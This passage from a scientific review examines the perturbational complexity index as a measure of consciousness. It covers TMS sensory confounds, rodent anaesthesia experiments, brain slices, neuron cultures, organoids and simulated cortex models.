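Conde, Tomasevic and colleagues (2019), in *The non-transcranial TMS-evoked potential is an inherent source of ambiguity*, compared real pulses with a realistic sham that imitated the click and the tap. They took the usual precautions of putting foam under the coil and playing masking noise. Even so, responses to real pulses over the prefrontal and parietal cortex closely resembled responses to the sham, in both their early and late parts. They concluded that studies should include a control that stimulates the senses in the same way as real pulses do.

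If most of the response came from the senses, PCI would mostly measure the brain's reaction to a click. It might still distinguish waking from deep sleep, because a sleeping brain processes sounds differently, but it would no longer bypass damaged hearing and sensory nerves.

Belardinelli and colleagues replied in the same year, accepting the warning but pointing out that the responses Conde's group recorded to both real and sham pulses differed substantially from those in many earlier studies. One possible explanation is that the real pulses hardly activated the cortex, leaving mainly the sensory response. Belardinelli's group treated the mismatch as a problem of reproducibility between laboratories. In response, Siebner, Conde and colleagues (2019) called for "mechanistic specificity and experimental rigor" in *Distilling the essence of TMS-evoked EEG potentials (TEPs)*.

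The timing of the sensory response matters for PCI. *Identifying site- and stimulation-specific TMS-evoked EEG potentials using a quantitative cosine similarity metric* used no masking noise, found that real and sham pulses produced different responses only in about the first 80 milliseconds, and advises caution about anything later. Casali and colleagues found that the growth of PCI differs most between conscious and unconscious people from 50 to 150 milliseconds, so without masking, much of that window would be suspect.

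PCI studies use noise to mask the click of the stimulation coil. In the recordings behind PCI-ST, volunteers adjusted the volume of noise tailored to the coil, up to a safety limit of 85 decibels. An unresponsive patient cannot say whether they still hear the click, so the operator has to guess. If masking fails, a hearing patient might score differently from a deaf patient with the same cortex.

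The best evidence that sensory responses do not explain the results comes from the implanted electrodes. Their electrical pulses make no click and do not stimulate the scalp, and the researchers excluded any that caused sensations or muscle twitches. PCI-ST still fell during sleep at all 42 sites, so the drop in complexity is not only a change in how the brain handles a noise. This does not show how much the click contributes to a given score from magnetic stimulation, or whether 0.31 would be the right threshold if the click were perfectly hidden.

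Researchers are still working on ways to tell the two kinds of response apart. *Recognizing EEG responses to active TMS vs sham stimulations* (Keihani and Ferrarelli, 2026) proposes objective criteria for doing so. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* has contributors from both sides of the 2019 dispute, including Siebner and Tomasevic from one side and Massimini and Rosanova from the other.

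### Sites, equipment and laboratories

A threshold is useful only if the same person gets roughly the same score when tested again. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* cites a preprint in which Caulfield and colleagues found PCI highly reliable, both within and between people. They stimulated the premotor, motor and parietal cortex, and scores were most repeatable at the motor and parietal sites.

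Equipment affects the brain's response to the pulse, but nobody has fully worked out how this changes PCI. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes an experiment on the motor cortex with monophasic pulses, in which the induced current flows mainly in one direction. Two of the three current directions tested did not evoke a response that normally peaks 15 milliseconds after the pulse. In another experiment, which tested 36 directions of the electric field, the responses at 20 and 40 milliseconds depended strongly on the direction. These effects come early, when PCI grows at a similar rate in every state, so they may affect the final score less than the shape of the response.

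The number of pulses averaged has a clearer effect. When Comolatti and colleagues recalculated PCI-ST from fewer pulses, scores in unconscious people hardly changed, but waking scores rose with every 25 extra pulses up to 150. A laboratory that averages 75 pulses will therefore tend to score conscious people lower than one that averages 200, even with identical machines, and may put some of them below the cut-off.

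Evidence that scores are comparable across laboratories is weaker. The Moscow replication by Sinitsyn and colleagues relied on matching equipment and help from Milan. A stronger test would measure the same volunteers in two laboratories that each followed the published method independently, and compare the scores.

### Checked against the original, or not

The new versions differ in whether anyone has compared them with the original on the same people.

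| Version | What changed | Same people as the original? | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI-ST, scalp | Calculation | Yes, and the same recordings | Its own, from 108 healthy people |
| PCI-ST, implanted electrodes | Pulse, recording and calculation | No | None |
| Auditory version | Stimulus and method of making the table | No | Fitted to its own 24 patients |
| Fluidity | No pulse, and a different measure | Yes, 15 volunteers | Fitted to those 15 volunteers |

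The comparison with the original PCI was cleanest for PCI-ST because both indices were calculated from the same recordings. Any disagreement must therefore come from the calculation, and the researchers can identify the four unresponsive patients whose classification changed. The comparison for fluidity was also good, but the ongoing EEG and the responses to pulses were recorded separately, so a small disagreement could reflect a change in the volunteer between recordings.

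The auditory version changed both the method and the people tested. If its scores differ from those of the original, the cause could be the sounds, the way the table was made or the patients at the Polish care centre. Testing more patients with sounds alone would give a more precise estimate of the error rate but would not separate these causes. Giving the same patients both the sounds and the magnetic pulses within a few days would do so, and would show whether the two tests pick out the same unresponsive patients. The same approach could work for implanted electrodes, because people with epilepsy could receive magnetic pulses before their surgery.

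## Rats and mice

Researchers applied the index to rats and mice mainly to find out why complexity falls along with consciousness. In animals, they can place electrodes at chosen sites inside a healthy brain and record single neurons, which they can rarely do in people. PCI-ST suits such recordings. Because an animal cannot describe what it experienced, researchers need some other way to decide when it was conscious.

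### Electrical pulses in the rat cortex

Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) describe their study, *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, as the first direct use of PCI in a living non-human animal. They fixed 16 steel screws through the skulls of adult male rats, with the tips resting on the membrane over the cortex. They also implanted a pair of fine wires in the secondary motor cortex, which resembles the premotor area that researchers often stimulate in people.

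After recovering from surgery, the rats got used to lying in a clear tube with their heads held still. A one-millisecond electrical pulse went through the wires every ten seconds, first while the rat was awake and then under propofol, ketamine or sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. Most rats received all three drugs, in random order and at least two days apart. A high-speed camera filming the whiskers of four rats detected no movement after single pulses, so the recordings probably don't include the brain's reaction to a twitch.

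PCI-ST was similar in every state immediately after the pulse and differed between states from about 80 milliseconds. Arena and colleagues therefore scored the response from 80 to 600 milliseconds. The last column of the table shows how long the response kept the same timing from one pulse to the next.

| Drug | Rats | PCI-ST awake | PCI-ST under the drug | Consistent timing, awake and under the drug |
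|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 9 | 42.4 | 6.6 | 320 ms, 130 ms |
| Sevoflurane | 10 | 32.5 | 8.6 | 270 ms, 120 ms |
| Ketamine | 8 | 41.8 | 21.1 | 320 ms, 230 ms |

Propofol reduced both quantities that make up PCI-ST. The average number of components fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the average number of transitions per component fell from 9.4 to 4.1. Ketamine had little effect on the number of components (4.4 awake, 3.6 under the drug) but cut the transitions per component from 9.4 to 5.5. So the response under ketamine still differed from place to place but changed less over time.

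### What replaces the report

In the human benchmark, people counted as unconscious only if they had been unresponsive and reported no experience afterwards. Rats can't report experience, so researchers can only test whether they respond. Arena and colleagues began with the righting reflex, an animal's tendency to turn over when laid on its back. In a pilot experiment on five rats, they found the lowest dose of each drug at which none of the rats made any movement to right itself. Rats at these doses still reacted to pain, so in the main experiment the researchers pinched the tail with forceps and raised the dose in small steps until the rat stopped reacting.

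Both tests measure responsiveness, which PCI was designed not to rely on. The righting reflex is an especially indirect sign of consciousness because the brainstem can produce it without the cortex. An animal might lose the reflex and still have experiences, as a dreaming person does.

Researchers infer that an unresponsive rat is unconscious by assuming that a drug which removes consciousness in people also removes it in rats. The assumption is reasonable because propofol and sevoflurane strengthen the same inhibitory receptors in both species, and in the rats they replaced fast, shallow EEG activity with large slow waves, as propofol does in people. But it can be no more secure than the human evidence, which depends on what volunteers remember. It also presupposes that the rat was conscious before it received the drug, so the human evidence supports only the claim that if awake rats are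 conscious, propofol probably makes them unconscious.

Rats' inability to report their experiences matters most for ketamine. In the study by Sarasso and colleagues, people who reported dreaming under ketamine scored almost as high as they did awake. The rats were as unresponsive under ketamine as under propofol. Their ketamine scores fell to about half the waking value but stayed well above their propofol scores.

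One explanation for the intermediate score is that rats have less experience under ketamine than people do. Another is that the drug's effect is unstable. Arena and colleagues cite a human study in which EEG under ketamine switched between periods of high and low complexity, and averaging responses across both could produce an intermediate score. The rats may also have received a relatively stronger dose. Or PCI-ST may respond to ketamine differently from the original index, since its benchmark included nobody under that drug. Researchers could compare human volunteers' scores with what they described on waking, but rats can't give such reports, so the intermediate score is consistent with a weaker dream, an intermittent dream or no dream.

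### Silences in the cortex

Rosanova and colleagues had inferred silences in unresponsive patients from a drop in fast EEG activity below its level before the pulse. Arena and colleagues also looked for this drop in rats. Under propofol it began about 80 milliseconds after the pulse, and the response lost its consistent timing soon afterwards.

The researchers also tested whether the pulse was too weak for a sedated brain by raising the current from 40 to 100 microamps in five of the rats. Under propofol, the first part of the response grew as it did in waking rats, but the silence that followed became deeper and longer. PCI-ST remained below the waking value in every animal at every strength. The longer silence fits the idea that neurons fall silent because they have just been active, so a stronger pulse silences them for longer.

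Ketamine complicates this account. Fast activity dropped at the same moment as under propofol, yet in nearly half the rats the response kept its consistent timing long after the drop. So a silence doesn't always end a complex response. But Arena and colleagues inferred the silences from EEG rather than recording the neurons. They note that ketamine raises ongoing activity, so a fall from that higher level might not mean the neurons had stopped firing.

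Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, recorded individual neurons as well as EEG. They placed 30 electrodes on the skull and inserted up to three Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that can pick up hundreds of cells. The mice stood on a wheel in the dark with their heads fixed, free to run or rest, and later breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane. The researchers judged a mouse unconscious when it did not react to a pinch or to an alcohol pad held near its nose.

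When a pulse reached the deep layers of the cortex in a waking mouse, nearby neurons fired within 25 milliseconds, fell silent for about 125 milliseconds and then fired again. The EEG showed two waves, at about 25 and 180 milliseconds, which matched the two periods of firing. So the waking cortex also goes silent after a pulse, but it recovers in an orderly way.

The recovery seems to involve the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. In the initial burst of activity, cortical neurons fired about 7 milliseconds before thalamic ones. After the silence, the thalamic neurons fired first, by about 36 milliseconds. In all 13 mice with suitable recordings, the late EEG wave was larger on trials when more thalamic neurons fired in rapid bursts. Claar and colleagues infer that the pulse travels from the cortex to the thalamus and back, and that the return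 signal produces the late wave. Under isoflurane, both the thalamic bursts and the late wave almost vanished.

These are correlations, and a firmer test would be to silence the thalamus in an awake mouse and see whether the late wave disappears. It is also unclear how far the finding applies beyond isoflurane, which suppresses thalamic bursting by its own chemical action. Claar and colleagues cite other work in which pulses set off thalamic bursts during non-REM sleep and under other anaesthetics, so the bursts alone do not indicate consciousness. People do not show the two large waves in response to magnetic pulses. An awake mouse and an awake person can both score high on PCI-ST even though their responses look different and may arise in different ways.

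### Running, resting and waking up

Across 31 recording sessions with 24 mice, PCI-ST averaged 45.5 awake and 16.5 under isoflurane, and it was higher awake in every session. In 13 mice that the researchers followed after turning off the gas, the average fell from 48.0 awake to 14.3 under isoflurane, then rose to 32.7 in the first half hour after the gas was off and 36.4 in the second. Twelve of the 13 scored higher in the first half hour than under the gas.

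In eight mice with enough data, the score averaged 55.2 when they were awake and resting, 39.9 while running and 14.0 under isoflurane. Running reduced thalamic bursts and shortened the response. Claar and colleagues suggest that complexity may peak at a moderate level of arousal, as performance on many tasks does. They could not rule out that some resting mice were asleep, but they think this unlikely because they tested the mice during the dark phase of the day, when mice are most active.

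There is no reason to think that a running mouse is less conscious than a resting one, so the 15-point gap between them must reflect something else about the state of the cortex. Human volunteers had steadier waking scores, but they were lying still, which covers a much narrower range of waking behaviour than resting and running. PCI-ST in mice can't be a simple scale of how conscious the animal is, even if it reliably falls by a large amount under anaesthesia.

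### A difference within an animal is not a threshold

Both experiments compared each animal with itself. This design is efficient because it cancels out whatever stays the same between the two recordings, such as the shape of the skull and the position of the wires. The comparison shows that isoflurane lowers a mouse's score. Classifying a mouse from a single recording is more demanding, because it requires a threshold that nearly all conscious mice exceed and nearly all unconscious mice do not.

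In mice, scores fell under isoflurane in every session, but a single cut-off would probably still misclassify some sessions. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation across sessions of about 20 awake and 13 under isoflurane. If the scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of 30 would misclassify about 22% of the waking sessions and 16% of the anaesthetised ones. These figures are rough, partly because scores cannot fall far below the isoflurane average of 16.5, but they are still far from the perfect separation in the human benchmark.

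Much of the variation in scores comes from the depth of the pulse. In waking mice, deep pulses gave an average score of 52.7 and shallow ones 35.6. In six of the rats, waking scores rose by about 45 points per millimetre of wire depth, so half a millimetre would change the score by about 23 points, roughly as much as ketamine did. Arena and colleagues found the same relation under ketamine but not under propofol or sevoflurane, where scores stayed low at any depth.

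A laboratory could reduce this variation by always pulsing the same layer, and could then record enough animals to derive a cut-off, but it would still have to decide how to label the rats under ketamine. A cut-off of 20 would probably separate waking from propofol, but the ketamine scores averaged 21 and varied widely, so some would fall on each side. Casarotto and colleagues could count human ketamine dreamers as conscious because they reported dreaming, and this helped to set the threshold. Rats can't report their experiences, so nobody can establish whether they are conscious under ketamine, even though their scores matter most to where the cut-off should be.

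A cut-off from one laboratory would not apply in another either. Arena and colleagues scored the response from 80 to 600 milliseconds after stimulation, recorded with 16 screws on the brain's surface, whereas Claar and colleagues scored it from 2 to 800 milliseconds, recorded with 30 electrodes on the skull. Including the early response, which is similar in every state, probably raises the scores of anaesthetised animals. The average scores of 16.5 in mice under isoflurane and 8.6 in rats under sevoflurane are therefore weak evidence that one group was more deeply unconscious than the other.

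Arena and colleagues write that using the human settings allows "direct interspecies comparison", and their waking average of 42 in rats is close to the human average of 48. But the human recordings differ in using magnetic pulses, 60 scalp electrodes and the first 300 milliseconds of the response, so the two averages could be close by coincidence. The direction of the change can still be compared, and it is the same in people, rats and mice.

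Other rodent studies, described by Claar and colleagues, support that conclusion. Dasilva and colleagues found that complexity fell step by step as mice went from light to deep isoflurane anaesthesia. In a 2023 study, Cavelli and colleagues recorded freely moving rats and mice and found lower scores in both natural and drug-induced unconscious states. The fall during sleep cannot be a side effect of an anaesthetic.

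### Measures without a pulse

Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024), in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, analysed the ongoing EEG of the rats from the 2021 study in the four seconds before each pulse. This let them compare PCI-ST, in the same animals and sessions, with measures that need no pulse. Lempel-Ziv complexity fell from 0.50 to 0.40 under propofol and from 0.48 to 0.41 under sevoflurane, but hardly changed under ketamine (0.49 to 0.47). Across all recordings, the rank correlation between Lempel-Ziv complexity and PCI-ST was 0.77.

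Nilsen and colleagues calculated five practical approximations to the phi of integrated information theory, and all five tended to rise, rather than fall, under anaesthesia. Geometric integrated information rose most clearly, from 0.027 to 0.063 under propofol. It correlated negatively with PCI-ST, about as strongly as Lempel-Ziv complexity correlated positively.

Taken at face value, the result would mean that anaesthetised rats were more conscious than waking ones. Nilsen and colleagues instead suggest that the approximations may not capture what the theory means by integration. Alternatively, an anaesthetised cortex may settle into a few states shared across many areas, or the thalamus may drive distant areas together and make them look connected. These explanations are plausible, and the last is the common-driver problem that led researchers to use pulses. But the result needs explaining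 only because researchers already assume that anaesthetised rats are unconscious. Comparing the ten measures can show which ones agree, but researchers still need that assumption to decide which direction of change is correct.

*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) relates PCI to the fluctuation-dissipation theorem from physics. According to this theorem, when a system is in thermal equilibrium, its spontaneous fluctuations predict how it will respond to a small push. For example, a speck of dust in still water jiggles at random, and its jiggling predicts how fast it would drift under a gentle pull. A brain constantly uses energy and is far from equilibrium, so the prediction fails, and the size of the failure measures how far from equilibrium the activity is.

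Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues estimated this failure by fitting a mathematical model to ongoing brain activity, then compared their estimates with PCI from real pulses. The rank correlation between the two was 0.84 in 15 volunteers recorded awake and anaesthetised, 0.60 in 17 brain-injured patients and 0.68 in eight mice. In the mice, both measures fell as the anaesthesia deepened, which by itself would make them correlate. After the researchers controlled for the depth of anaesthesia, the evidence for an association was weaker but still statistically significant (p = 0.037).

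The mouse experiments compared three depths of isoflurane but had no waking condition, so they show that PCI varies among anaesthetised mice, not that it distinguishes them from waking mice. The researchers also calculated PCI from the combined firing of neurons near each electrode, which gives yet another scale, and they advise caution in comparing their equilibrium measure between species. Marcello Massimini, one of the developers of PCI, declares in the paper that he is a co-founder and shareholder of Intrinsic Powers, a University of Milan spin-off, and that he and two colleagues are named on a patent application for assessing consciousness.

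### What a high waking score adds

Most people who study animals already believe that waking rats are conscious, partly because rats behave flexibly, respond to pain and have brains built on the same plan as ours. A high PCI-ST score adds to this evidence only to the extent that the score is more likely if rats are conscious than if they are not.

Suppose that someone is 90% confident that waking rats are conscious and thinks a high score is twice as likely if they are conscious as if they are not. A high score would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, and the person's confidence to about 95%. The same evidence would change confidence more for a species whose consciousness is disputed, for example from 20% to 33%.

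The factor of two is hard to justify. The human data compare conscious and unconscious states of the same kind of brain, but here the comparison is between a conscious waking rat and an imaginary one that behaves the same but experiences nothing. Nobody has measured PCI in such an animal. Its cortex would still have to combine information from many places to guide its behaviour, so it might respond to a pulse in just as complex a way. The nearest human counterparts are patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, most of whom score low although their eyes are open. Their scores show that being awake is not enough for a high PCI. But these patients have severe brain injuries and show almost no behaviour, so they are a poor guide to a healthy rat that behaves normally.

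The more distant a species is from humans, the harder it is to estimate how much more likely a high PCI score is in a conscious animal than in an unconscious one. An animal whose brain has no layered cortex might produce complex responses for reasons unrelated to experience, or simple ones because the researchers stimulated the wrong place. PCI could contribute most in these distant species, but they are also the species where there is least reason to trust it. If a high score were only 1.1 times as likely in a conscious animal, it would raise a 20% probability of consciousness to about 22%.

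According to Arena and colleagues, nobody had applied PCI to a living non-human animal before 2021. The later studies of living animals that Claar and colleagues review used rats and mice, and none of the four papers discussed here gives a PCI value for a non-human primate, bird, fish, octopus or insect. Nilsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of fruit flies, in which Leung and colleagues found that a structure of integrated information collapsed under an anaesthetic. That measure uses ongoing activity, so it is not a form of PCI.

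Comparing one animal's responses across different states could still be informative in such species. If an octopus's responses became simpler during sleep and anaesthesia and recovered on waking, that would be a reason to think that octopuses, if they are conscious, are conscious mainly when awake or in sleep states with equally complex responses. It would not settle whether they are conscious at all. Most people accept that rats are conscious, and knowing when they are has a practical use. A rat under ketamine lies as still as one under propofol, but its higher score is a reason to take seriously the possibility that it is experiencing something.

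## Brain slices, cell cultures and organoids

Researchers can add a single chemical to a piece of cortex kept alive in a dish, stimulate the tissue, and then wash the chemical out. This makes it easier than in a whole animal to find out what raises or lowers the complexity of a response. Hardly anyone believes that such tissue is conscious, so these experiments also show how researchers interpret a score that they would take as a sign of consciousness in a patient.

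### Sixteen electrodes on a slice

In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) adapted the index to slices of ferret visual cortex, 0.4 millimetres thick and kept in warm, oxygenated fluid. A flexible probe with 16 electrodes covered an area of about 3 by 0.9 millimetres, with half the electrodes over the upper layers of the cortex and half over the lower ones. Another electrode delivered a 0.1-millisecond electrical pulse to the deep layers about every ten seconds, 15 times in each condition.

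The researchers did not need source modelling, because each electrode picks up mainly the tissue next to it. They used the fast part of each electrode's signal to estimate, 200 times a second, how much the nearby neurons were firing. An entry in the activation matrix is 1 when average firing after the pulse is significantly above or below that electrode's baseline. The Lempel-Ziv count and the normalisation are the same as in the original index. With 16 rows and two seconds of response, the matrix has about 6,400 entries, compared with about 106,000 in the earlier human example.

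### From slow waves to a wake-like state

Neurons in an untreated slice fire together for about 0.3 seconds, fall silent for nearly five seconds and then fire again, much as cortical neurons do in deep sleep. To imitate waking, D'Andola and colleagues added norepinephrine, which the brainstem supplies to the cortex during waking, and carbachol, which mimics acetylcholine. In other slices they added kainate, which makes neurons more excitable.

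| Condition | Slices | Firing rate, relative to the active periods of slow waves | Slice PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 29 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Norepinephrine and carbachol | 14 | 1.5 | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | 2.6 | 0.117 |

Norepinephrine and carbachol together raised the score by 79%. In the slow-wave state, the neurons fell silent after the pulse, as in deep sleep. This cut off the pulse's effects, and the score stopped growing after about a quarter of a second. With the two drugs, the silence was shorter, further waves of activity followed at consistent times, and the score kept growing for up to two seconds.

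The drugs work mainly by closing potassium channels, which are one suspected cause of the silences that Rosanova and colleagues found in unresponsive patients. D'Andola and colleagues therefore suggest using slices to look for drugs that might restore complexity in patients whose cortex has survived but lost its input from the brainstem.

In slices of visual cortex, kainate increased firing more than the other two drugs and made ongoing activity more irregular, but it barely changed the score. So more firing and more irregular activity do not necessarily make the response to a pulse more complex. In 21 slices from other areas, kainate did raise the score, though by less than norepinephrine and carbachol, so excitability probably has some effect.

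The kainate slices also show that baseline firing cannot explain the whole difference in scores between wake-like and slow-wave slices. The matrix records both rises and falls in firing, but a fall can only register if the neurons were already firing. Slow-wave slices are silent most of the time, so less of their response can register, and a wake-like slice could score higher simply because its baseline is more active. But the kainate slices also had an active baseline and still scored low.

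### Blocking inhibition

Inhibitory neurons release a chemical called GABA, which acts quickly through GABA-A receptors and slowly through GABA-B receptors. In *Impact of GABA_A and GABA_B Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) blocked each type of receptor in turn, starting from either slow waves or a wake-like state. They produced the wake-like state with the same two drugs as in 2017, plus a slightly cooler bath with less calcium. In 20 slices, the average score rose from 0.103 during slow waves to 0.141 in the wake-like state.

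When the researchers blocked GABA-A receptors in wake-like slices, the score fell as the dose rose. At the highest dose, it was lower than during slow waves, and the neurons fired in the synchronised bursts typical of epilepsy. Blocking these receptors during slow waves also lowered the score. Blocking GABA-B receptors lowered the score significantly during slow waves, but in the wake-like state the drop was not statistically significant in the seven slices tested.

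Propofol strengthens GABA-A inhibition and lowers PCI in people, but removing that inhibition also lowered the score in slices. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues propose that complexity is highest at an intermediate level of inhibition. Their slice experiments only removed inhibition, and the evidence about adding it comes from a simulated network, which scored 0.08 at normal inhibition, 0.10 with 20% more and 0.09 with 90% more. The proposal may be right, but neither score with added inhibition fell below the normal score.

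The study also shows that a single slice's score is hard to interpret on its own. Scores during slow waves ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 across 58 slices, so the average wake-like score was about the same as the highest slow-wave score. The wake-like average was also well below the 0.184 reported in 2017, although the two studies share a senior researcher and much of their method. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues changed the bath, gave about 40 pulses instead of 15, and counted only activity that stayed above the cut-off for more than 50 milliseconds. The number of pulses alone has a small effect. In nine slices, the score was 0.092 with 15 pulses and about 0.084 with 30 or more.

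### Neurons without their architecture

A slice keeps the layers and local connections that the cortex formed in the animal. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, asked whether neurons without this structure would behave the same way. They separated the cortical cells of rat embryos with an enzyme and spread them over a grid with 59 recording electrodes, where the neurons grew new connections more or less at random. After five to seven weeks, the cultures fired in synchronised bursts with slow oscillations resembling those of sleep.

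The researchers gave 120 pulses at each of two sites in nine cultures, before and after adding carbachol. They hoped to reproduce the rise in complexity seen in slices, animals and people.

Part of the earlier result replicated. Carbachol weakened the slow oscillations, broke up the bursts and made the neurons less synchronised, and the first reaction to a pulse became smaller, as it does on waking. Neural complexity, a measure that Tononi and Edelman proposed in 1994, rose by about 130% in the ongoing activity. But PCI rose by only 22%. Colombi and colleagues cite rises of roughly 80% for slices and 100% for people between deep sleep and waking.

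Even the 22% rise depends heavily on one culture, in which the response to the pulse shrank and source entropy fell sharply. These changes can raise the score even if the response is no more varied. Without this culture, the rise was 11% and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067). When the researchers calculated PCI from slower voltage changes instead of neuronal firing, it barely changed, going from 0.207 to 0.214.

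Colombi and colleagues attribute the gap to the cultures' missing architecture. Carbachol made individual neurons fire more independently, which raises the complexity of ongoing activity even if the neurons hardly affect one another. But a complex response to a pulse requires activity to travel through the network and return, which probably depends on strong lateral connections and feedback loops that randomly connected cultures lack.

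This is plausible, but the slices and cultures differed in more than architecture. The slices received norepinephrine as well as carbachol, and Colombi and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of drugs in cultures. Differences in the analysis could also have hidden an increase in the cultures' scores. Colombi and colleagues scored only the first 500 milliseconds, whereas scores in wake-like slices kept growing for two seconds. They also set the error threshold for significant activity at 5%, compared with less than 0.1% in the 2017 slice study. The extra chance activity could have raised the scores before the drug and left less room for an increase. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to give slices and cultures the same drugs and pulses and analyse the recordings in the same way. They could also guide how the cells connect as they grow, which Colombi and colleagues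 say is already possible.

### Organoids

A brain organoid is a three-dimensional piece of tissue, a few millimetres across, that grows from human stem cells and partly organises itself like a developing brain. Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Cerebral organoids*, suggested that organoids might one day be able to feel pain. Because an organoid cannot report or show pain, they proposed a version of PCI as a starting point for a test, perhaps using light to stimulate the neurons and imaging to record them. They wanted a test partly because anaesthetising organoids as a precaution would alter the activity researchers wanted to study.

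They acknowledge that validating a cut-off would be the hard part. They plan to begin with adult humans in different states, then move to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. This would show whether one measure gives sensible results across very different brains, but only the adult humans can say whether they were conscious. Researchers can at least check that the score changes as rats and newborns sleep and wake, but an organoid has no behaviour that distinguishes one state from another.

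No PCI value for an organoid appears to have been published as of October 2026, although the equipment exists. *Patient-derived brain organoids reveal divergent neuronal activity across subpopulations* describes organoids about 60 days old on a 60-electrode array with the same spacing as the one Colombi and colleagues used. But the experimenters sent trains of pulses through four pairs of electrodes at once to see how the organoids' activity changed afterwards, whereas PCI needs many separate pulses at one site. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) comes closer, using dense electrode arrays to stimulate one spot and record how activity spreads. Its subtitle refers to "repeated-stimulation depression". If responses weaken with repetition, averaging them would be a problem, because PCI assumes that every pulse evokes much the same response.

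Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, cites data showing that the ongoing activity of ten-month-old cortical organoids resembles the EEG of some preterm babies. This resemblance is a sign of development, but it doesn't show how an organoid would respond to a pulse. In Colombi and colleagues' cultures, ongoing activity became much more complex while the response to a pulse barely changed.

### One number, two readings

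One of those cultures scored 0.22 before carbachol and 0.35 after it. The second score is above the human threshold and equal to that of one person who dreamed under ketamine, but nobody concluded that the rat neurons had become conscious. D'Andola and colleagues write that the slice index has "obviously no relevance for consciousness" because, unlike the human index, it isn't calibrated on reports.

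The slice and culture versions of the index have not been calibrated, which is a good reason not to apply the human threshold to them. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) groups them with the original because they share an aim, but notes that their methods differ. For example, the formula that Colombi and colleagues print uses a natural logarithm, while the original uses base 2. If they calculated their score that way, their 0.35 would be about 0.50 under the original formula. The missing calibration leaves open whether the tissue is conscious, so researchers' confidence that slices are unconscious must have some other basis.

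Suppose a high score were as strong evidence of consciousness in a slice as in the earlier example of unresponsive patients, where it raised the probability from 15% to 81%. Someone who thought a slice had a one in 10,000 chance of being conscious would then raise that to about 0.2%. It is therefore reasonable to interpret the same score differently in the two cases, provided the low starting probability is reasonable. Someone who started at 1% would end up at 19%, which is high enough to worry about.

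A slice has no senses and cannot move, but these common reasons for a low starting figure are weak because PCI was designed to work without either. A better reason is that a slice is a tiny fragment with no long-range connections. Nobody thinks such a fragment has a separate experience while it is still part of an awake ferret's brain, and cutting it out only removes connections. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about what consciousness requires that the slice experiments did not test. Someone who thinks small networks can have a little experience could accept all the slice results and still disagree.

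The different treatment of slices and organoids is harder to justify. Massimini was a senior author of the slice study and a co-author of the organoid proposal, which cites the slice version as a step towards a test. Yet a ferret slice comes from a brain with fully formed layers and connections, while Lavazza and Massimini wrote in 2018 that no one had yet shown that organoids form even the most elementary circuits. On anatomy alone, the slice was more likely to be conscious. Organoids differ in that their cells are human, and researchers can keep them alive for more than a year and expect to grow larger ones. These are good reasons to prepare a test early, but they are not evidence that organoids are closer to consciousness than slices.

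Researchers could test whether the difference is more than custom by recording a ferret slice and a human organoid with the same electrodes, pulses and analysis. They should state beforehand what they would conclude if both gave the same high score. If they would treat that score as a warning sign in the organoid but not in the slice, they would need to explain why.

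## Simulated brains and artificial neural networks

In a simulated brain, unlike a slice of real neurons in a dish, the pulse, the cortex and the response are all numbers in a computer program. Researchers can still calculate PCI from them in much the same way. A few have tried something similar on artificial neural networks, which learn to do tasks and copy the brain only loosely.

### Simulated waking and simulated sleep

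Goldman and colleagues simulated the cortex as 68 regions. Simulating every neuron would take far too much computing, so they used a few equations per region to track the average firing rates of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They used scans that trace the nerve fibres in a person's brain to set the strength of the connection between each pair of regions and the time a signal takes to cross it.

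One setting, adaptation, switches the model between waking and sleep. Adaptation is the tendency of neurons to become less excitable after firing, and acetylcholine suppresses it in the waking brain. With adaptation at 0 picoamps, the regions fire irregularly and out of step. At 60 picoamps they fire together, fall silent together and start again, as the cortex does in deep sleep.

The researchers imitated a magnetic pulse by raising the firing rate in the right premotor region for 50 milliseconds and ran each condition 40 times. In the sleep-like state the response was strong but brief and local. In the wake-like state it was weaker but lasted longer and reached many more regions, much as Massimini and colleagues had found in people. PCI was higher at low adaptation and dropped sharply between 40 and 60 picoamps.

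*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to simulate anaesthetics. Propofol prolongs inhibitory signals, and drugs that block NMDA receptors shorten excitatory ones, so the researchers changed how quickly each kind of signal decays. They ran each condition 60 times.

| Simulated state | Adaptation | Inhibitory decay time | Excitatory decay time | PCI compared with simulated waking |
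|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 5 pA | 5 ms | 5 ms | – |
| Propofol | 30 pA | 7 ms | 5 ms | Lower (p ≈ 10⁻²⁸) |
| NMDA blockade | 30 pA | 5 ms | 3.75 ms | Lower (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁷) |
| Non-REM sleep | 120 pA | 5 ms | 5 ms | Lower (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸) |

The tiny p-values mean that the difference is very consistent from run to run, not that the model closely resembles a brain. Running the program more often can make them smaller.

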